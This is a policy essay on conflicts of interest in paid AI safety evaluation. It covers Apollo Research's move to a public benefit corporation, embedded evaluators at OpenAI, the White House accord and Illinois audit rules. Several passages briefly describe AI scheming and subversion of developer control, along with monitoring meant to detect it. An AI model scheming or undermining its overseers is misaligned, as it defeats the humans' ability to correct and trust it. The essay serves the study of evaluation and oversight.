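People on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, worried about competition between evaluators when METR was still called ARC Evals. *Would more model evals teams be good* describes two possible markets. If governments required a certificate before a company could train or release a model, companies might choose the most lenient evaluator. If companies bought tests because failures were expensive, evaluators might instead compete to find the most bugs. Even then, according to the post, the easiest bugs to find may have little to do with rare catastrophes.

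The commercial firms work mostly in the second market, as the prizes that Anthropic and Meta sponsor suggest. The incentives change when a company uses the same results to reassure the public.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) treats public assessment as a separate job with its own conditions, including that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Anthropic has engaged the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, along with METR and SecureBio, so it does not rule out for-profit companies.

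Commenters on the LessWrong post suggested ways to make lenience less profitable. One was to mix deliberately flawed models with the real ones without telling evaluators which were which. This would expose evaluators who passed a flawed model, but someone would have to build a dangerous model for the purpose, and evaluators might still recognize the real one.

One commenter suggested making evaluators pay for their mistakes. Suppose an evaluator charges $500,000 and must pay the client $5 million if it misses a serious flaw. With a 10% chance of missing one, its average payout would equal its whole fee. Extra testing that cut the chance to 5% would reduce the average payout by $250,000. The payment would have to be much smaller than the client's own losses from a failure, or the client could profit from failing. The commenter conceded that the scheme would not work for extinction risks, because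 nobody would be alive to collect the payment.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would stake their own money on their judgement of a developer's risk. This proposal has the same weakness with catastrophes too large for any insurer to cover.

There is no known documented case of a paid AI testing firm softening a finding to please a client. Bak-Coleman's list of conflicts includes an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic while working on METR's assessment of the company. That tie could have biased the assessment, but it does not show that it did. The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance, because a softened private report would normally stay private. In Gujarat, a second team had to take its own measurements to show how badly auditors had misreported pollution. Nobody appears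 to have done a similar check on commercial red-teaming.

### Customers, investors and risks without a buyer

In *AI safety needs startups*, Mawby and Landes argue broadly for companies. Both have an interest in the question, since Mawby is building an AI safety company and Landes works for BlueDot, which helps people start them. They call revenue "a reality check", because customers stop paying for things they don't need, while a researcher with a grant can spend years on the wrong problem. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* argues similarly that organizations that live on revenue are likely to use resources better than those spending other people's money.

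*Should you start a for-profit AI safety org* argues that customers pay to solve their own immediate problems, so a company may get very good at selling things that do nothing for AI safety. One commenter with long experience on charity boards replied that testing is a special case, since an evaluation achieves nothing unless an AI company adopts it. The answer was that a widely adopted evaluation might still have nothing to do with the risk of extinction.

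Promptfoo's success supports both sides of this exchange. Hundreds of thousands of developers have used its tests, far more than are likely to run a typical research group's evaluation. But developers have mostly used the tests to look for leaked data, prompt injection, and chatbots that offer unauthorized refunds, which are problems businesses already know they have.

Access to capital is another common argument for companies. In 2023, Eric Ho argued in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* that venture capital would let safety organizations grow faster than donations could. Mawby and Landes estimate that venture investment in AI was about $190 billion in 2025, and add that charities depend on a few funders who may change their minds.

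Recent fundraising figures are less one-sided. METR, a nonprofit, received $71 million in commitments over six months, well above the $40 million round raised by Gray Swan, a company. Access to capital may be a better reason to form a company for a new evaluator that the main donors have turned down.

Investors also want something in return. A commenter under *Don't default to nonprofit*, on the EA Forum, objected that founders who sell shares immediately lose autonomy. Gray Swan plans to spend part of its new funding on selling to more businesses, as investors would expect, and studying the most dangerous models may not be the quickest way to grow. Selling the company can change its work even more, as happened at Haize.

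Companies have a clearer advantage in hiring, because they can offer stock and METR can't, though stock may not be enough. In *Why eval startups fail*, Liao (2025) argued that people who can design good evaluations leave for other work in AI development, where they earn more and have more influence. He also thought evaluation startups struggled to find customers, and he had seen none succeed outside safety evaluation.

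One commenter on Mawby and Landes's post argued that AI safety companies almost always end up making things worse. The reply acknowledged that Anthropic began as a safety company and now speeds up AI development, but said there were too few examples to call this a pattern.

The hardest objection for companies to answer is that there may be no customers for tests of the worst risks. A business that buys a chatbot would bear only a tiny part of the harm from a global catastrophe, so it has little reason to pay for a test that might prevent one. Marius Hobbhahn argues in *The case for AGI safety products* that profit and safety align well enough in at least some cases.

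Frontier AI companies pay for some tests of severe misuse, such as Irregular's work on cyberattacks, perhaps because they would get much of the blame for an attack. It is less clear who would pay to find out whether a model is deceiving its developer, if the developer would rather release it on time.

Being a nonprofit doesn't automatically solve this. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that outside evaluation as a whole has ended up helping AI companies, and names METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute alongside Apollo Research.

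## 2026: Apollo Research becomes a company and governments ask for outside audits

Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme, that is, secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. It started in 2023 as a nonprofit project under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that accepts donations for a newer group. On 20 January 2026 it announced it was leaving the sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC).

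Apollo Research (2026) wrote that it became a company because demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand. It also expected frontier AI safety to become a large market, which it wanted to help shape. METR's fundraising later that year suggests that a nonprofit evaluator can grow too.

Apollo set up a separate product team, which began with software for monitoring and controlling AI coding agents. To pay for it, Apollo raised a seed round, an early investment in a startup, led by the venture firm 50Y. The other investors were Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund, Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson. None of the investors is a frontier AI company. Apollo's announcement doesn't include the amount raised. Donors would continue to pay for part of Apollo's governance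 work and some of its research.

The new company also needed the intellectual property that the nonprofit had developed with donors' money. A low price would have passed some of that money to the company's investors. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the property, and the company paid the nonprofit that amount. Apollo had said publicly in 2023 that it might become a PBC, so its donors had some warning.

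Evaluations have since become less central to Apollo. They are now its second priority, behind research on whether and how scheming will arise in future models (Apollo Research, *Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). Apollo's reason is that tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. Research on future scheming is probably harder to sell than evaluations, so Apollo doesn't appear to have made the change to please investors or increase revenue.

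### What the mission seats can prevent

Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders. A special mandate lets them put the mission first. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project. The board had three seats when this was announced, so a second mission director will join only if the board grows to six seats.

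Under ordinary majority voting, the other two directors can outvote Kokotajlo. If the board grows, his share of the vote will fall to a quarter with four directors and a fifth with five. With six directors, two would be mission directors, which would bring their share back to a third. They would then need one other director's vote to force a 3–3 tie, which would normally block a proposal, and two other directors' votes to pass one of their own.

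The announcement gives mission directors no veto and doesn't explain who can appoint or remove them, though Apollo said it was still working on other governance measures. If investors could replace a mission director who opposed them, the seat would do little to protect the mission. Even an outvoted director can learn about the company's plans early, argue against them and resign publicly.

The board seats are most useful for big decisions, such as whether to sell the company, as the owners of Lakera and Haize Labs did. They are less useful for preventing softened findings, because a board would rarely read a draft evaluation.

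### Hobbhahn's case for safety products

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, published a personal essay, *The case for AGI safety products*, alongside the announcement. He argues that some products can make money now and also make AGI safer. He uses "AGI" to mean AI that can do safety research projects that would take a human expert six months or more.

The argument holds only if what a company learns from its customers is still useful for much more capable AI. For example, a business might buy access controls to protect its data from intruders and dishonest employees, and similar controls could restrict an AI agent that turned against its developer. A company with many customers also sees more real failures than a research group would.

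Hobbhahn thinks the market could be large, and points out that IT security is about 5–10% of the IT market. He also expects AI to do more of the safety research, which takes a lot of computing power. He estimated that an organization could spend $10–100 million on this in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that venture capital would supply the money faster than donors.

Hobbhahn doesn't extend the argument to all safety work. He would leave theory and most governance research to nonprofits, and he writes that even his best example, monitoring, has not been proven in practice. He also worries that a company could get "pulled sideways" by profit. An evaluator's clients might ask it for training environments, the practice tasks that developers use to improve their models, and these might be more profitable than safety tests. If the evaluator sold them, it would be helping to build the models it was supposed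 to judge. Hobbhahn admits that a founder can nearly always find a reason why the profitable choice is also good for safety, and he worries about doing this himself.

One commenter, who was also considering building monitors, objected that safety products could make AI development more profitable, because businesses will buy more AI agents if the agents are more reliable. Someone replied on Apollo's behalf that its monitors might well make agents more useful, but were unlikely to advance the frontier because hundreds of people at AI companies already work on that full-time.

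Another commenter advised founders to start with whatever sells and build the safer product once they have more money and staff. This may be how startups survive, but it closely resembles the sideways pull that Hobbhahn describes.

A third doubted that a safety company needs to be a PBC, since the head of an ordinary company can already defend an unprofitable choice as good for business in the long run. Someone from another safety startup, Fulcrum Research, replied that investors in two such companies had not minded their being PBCs. If both are right, becoming a PBC has little downside for a startup but may not change much.

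Hobbhahn's argument is stronger for monitoring software than for public assessments. A customer may eventually notice that a monitor missed something, while a reader of a system card has no similar way to discover that an evaluator was too lenient.

### Apollo's work inside OpenAI

In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies promised to host embedded evaluators and give them nearly the same access as employees. Apollo Research supported the idea. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the danger during that time depends partly on how well the company monitors the model.

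Apollo's proposal, in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is that evaluators should try to verify or disprove specific safety claims and report the results publicly. The claims concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developer's control over it or its successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

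- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming found no tendency towards it.
- No model attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
- The developer would detect a model's reasoning about it.

A single attempt would disprove the third claim, but an evaluator could support it only by searching a great many internal records, which is why Apollo wants so much access.

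OpenAI agreed to a trial in November in which six Apollo staff will work inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any removals affect its conclusions.

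The rule for conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so. These terms are much better than METR's in its early work, so a for-profit evaluator can evidently negotiate a right to publish bad news.

Mowshowitz welcomed the trial but thought it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on 12 September. The trial is also shorter than some researchers want. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter.

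It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo. In its January announcement, Apollo mentioned "quickly growing market demand" for its research and evaluations, which suggests it has paying clients, but it named no clients or fees. OpenAI offers its outside assessors money or credits, so Apollo has probably at least had the chance to accept them. Apollo published norms on conflicts of interest in November 2025, two months before it announced its investors and product team.

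Apollo's monitoring product could create a conflict of interest even if Apollo charged nothing for evaluations. Part of Apollo's job at OpenAI is to judge whether OpenAI would detect subversion. If OpenAI also bought Apollo's monitoring software, Apollo would be selling defences to a client whose defences it tests, much as Gray Swan does.

OpenAI also chose two nonprofits, METR and Transluce, and another company, Goodfire. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

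Legal form matters here because a nonprofit has no owners who could get rich from selling it to a client. The chance of a $5 billion sale could influence an evaluator far more than a $2 million fee. Goodfire's refusal suggests that its owners were not desperate to sell, but another company's owners might be.

### The White House accord

Governments have started asking AI companies to get outside audits. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and in December they agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must hire an external auditor by 31 December. By the end of January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for its safety controls and should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.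 The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The companies choose their own auditors, as in any client-pays arrangement. The published list of deadlines doesn't define independence or favour either legal form. It came out only four weeks before the hiring deadline, so companies will probably hire evaluators they already know.

OpenAI says its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are part of how it is meeting its commitments under the accord. Anthropic has engaged evaluators such as Accenture and METR, but they may not be its auditors under the accord.

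Audits of six companies would be a small market. If each company bought one deeper audit a year at $1 million, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, the total would be $6 million. That is less than a tenth of what donors committed to METR in six months of 2026. To grow much larger, a firm would have to charge more or sell other services, and accounting firms got into trouble by selling other services to the clients they audited.

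### The Illinois audit law

Illinois went further with SB 315, which makes audits compulsory. According to Latham & Watkins, the California and New York laws require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but don't require an audit. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the Illinois House passed the bill 110–0 in May 2026, and the governor signed it in July.

The audit rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* cover developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. From 2028, each developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the law's requirements for its safety framework, the published document explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the results. Neither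 side may have a financial interest in the other.

Under the law, the auditor can be either a nonprofit or a company, so METR could do the work for free and Apollo could charge for it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, so it presumably couldn't hire Goodfire as its auditor while it kept its stake. OpenAI could, because the rule covers only a developer's ties to its own auditor, not a competitor's.

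A nonprofit could fail the same test. Epoch AI invests some of its money in AI stocks, and owning shares in a developer would probably disqualify it from auditing that developer. The law is less strict about individual staff. The report must list their conflicts of interest, but the law doesn't ban them from the audit.

The independence rules omit several protections common in accounting. They don't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, bar the auditor from selling that client other services, or require the developer to change auditors after some years. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which may impose some of these limits, but it is unclear how standards written for financial accounts will apply to AI.

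The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, so officials may struggle to tell whether a developer has hidden a real trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

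The law also requires narrower work than Apollo's or METR's. The auditor checks whether the developer has a proper framework and follows it, and assesses the developer's internal controls, but doesn't have to run its own tests on the model. A developer with a lax framework could pass as long as the framework covered the required subjects. A large accounting or consulting firm that hires some AI experts may be better suited to this work than a small group of researchers.

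Congress could eventually create a larger market for audits. According to DLA Piper, independent audits are under consideration in a bipartisan discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act". If a federal law required equivalent or stricter audits, Illinois could let companies follow that law instead.

### Remedies that don't depend on legal form

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of both nonprofit and for-profit evaluators. Under its conditions, no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator. The evaluator should do no other significant business with these companies, refuse any payment that depends on its findings, and have funding it can count on after an unflattering report.

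The condition on other business is stricter than the Illinois law. It could prevent Apollo from assessing OpenAI if OpenAI became a major customer for Apollo's monitoring software. Kokotajlo signed the letter in a personal capacity, so at least one Apollo director supports the condition.

The AI Evaluator Forum says METR, SecureBio and Transluce have made early use of AEF-1, its standard for evaluators. The standard's main weakness is that companies don't have to use it. A company that dislikes its terms can hire an evaluator that hasn't adopted it, and a strict evaluator may lose work to a more lenient one. The letter calls for standardized, enforced conditions.

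Disclosure would be cheaper. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works, proposes adding standard information about each evaluation to a company's system card, including who did it, what access they had and how they protected its integrity. The card could also list the evaluator's fees. But a reader who learns that OpenAI paid an evaluator $1 million still can't tell whether the money changed the result.

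Barnes and the Tech Policy Press proposal both support pooled funding, but if the companies that paid into the pool also ran it, they could jointly favour evaluators they found easy to work with.

Having a third party assign auditors would deal with that problem more directly. Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat as part of a larger package of changes. In Illinois, the obvious choice would be the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, which administers much of the law. The main difficulty is that the agency would need enough AI expertise to match evaluators to companies.

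Rotation, which makes a client change auditors every few years, looks weaker on its own. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't stop auditors from misreporting pollution, and an embedded evaluator may need months to understand a company's systems.

Government testing would avoid fees from AI companies, but in the US it is voluntary and rather secretive. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order for reviews of advanced models, which Fortune (2026) described as a voluntary collaboration with companies. Officials finished the framework for the reviews by 1 August, according to Semafor, but the White House wouldn't say whether it would publish it.

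On 9 September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies, urged the president to release the White House AI framework. Without it, outsiders can't judge how thorough the reviews are, even if the government has no financial reason to be lenient with the companies.
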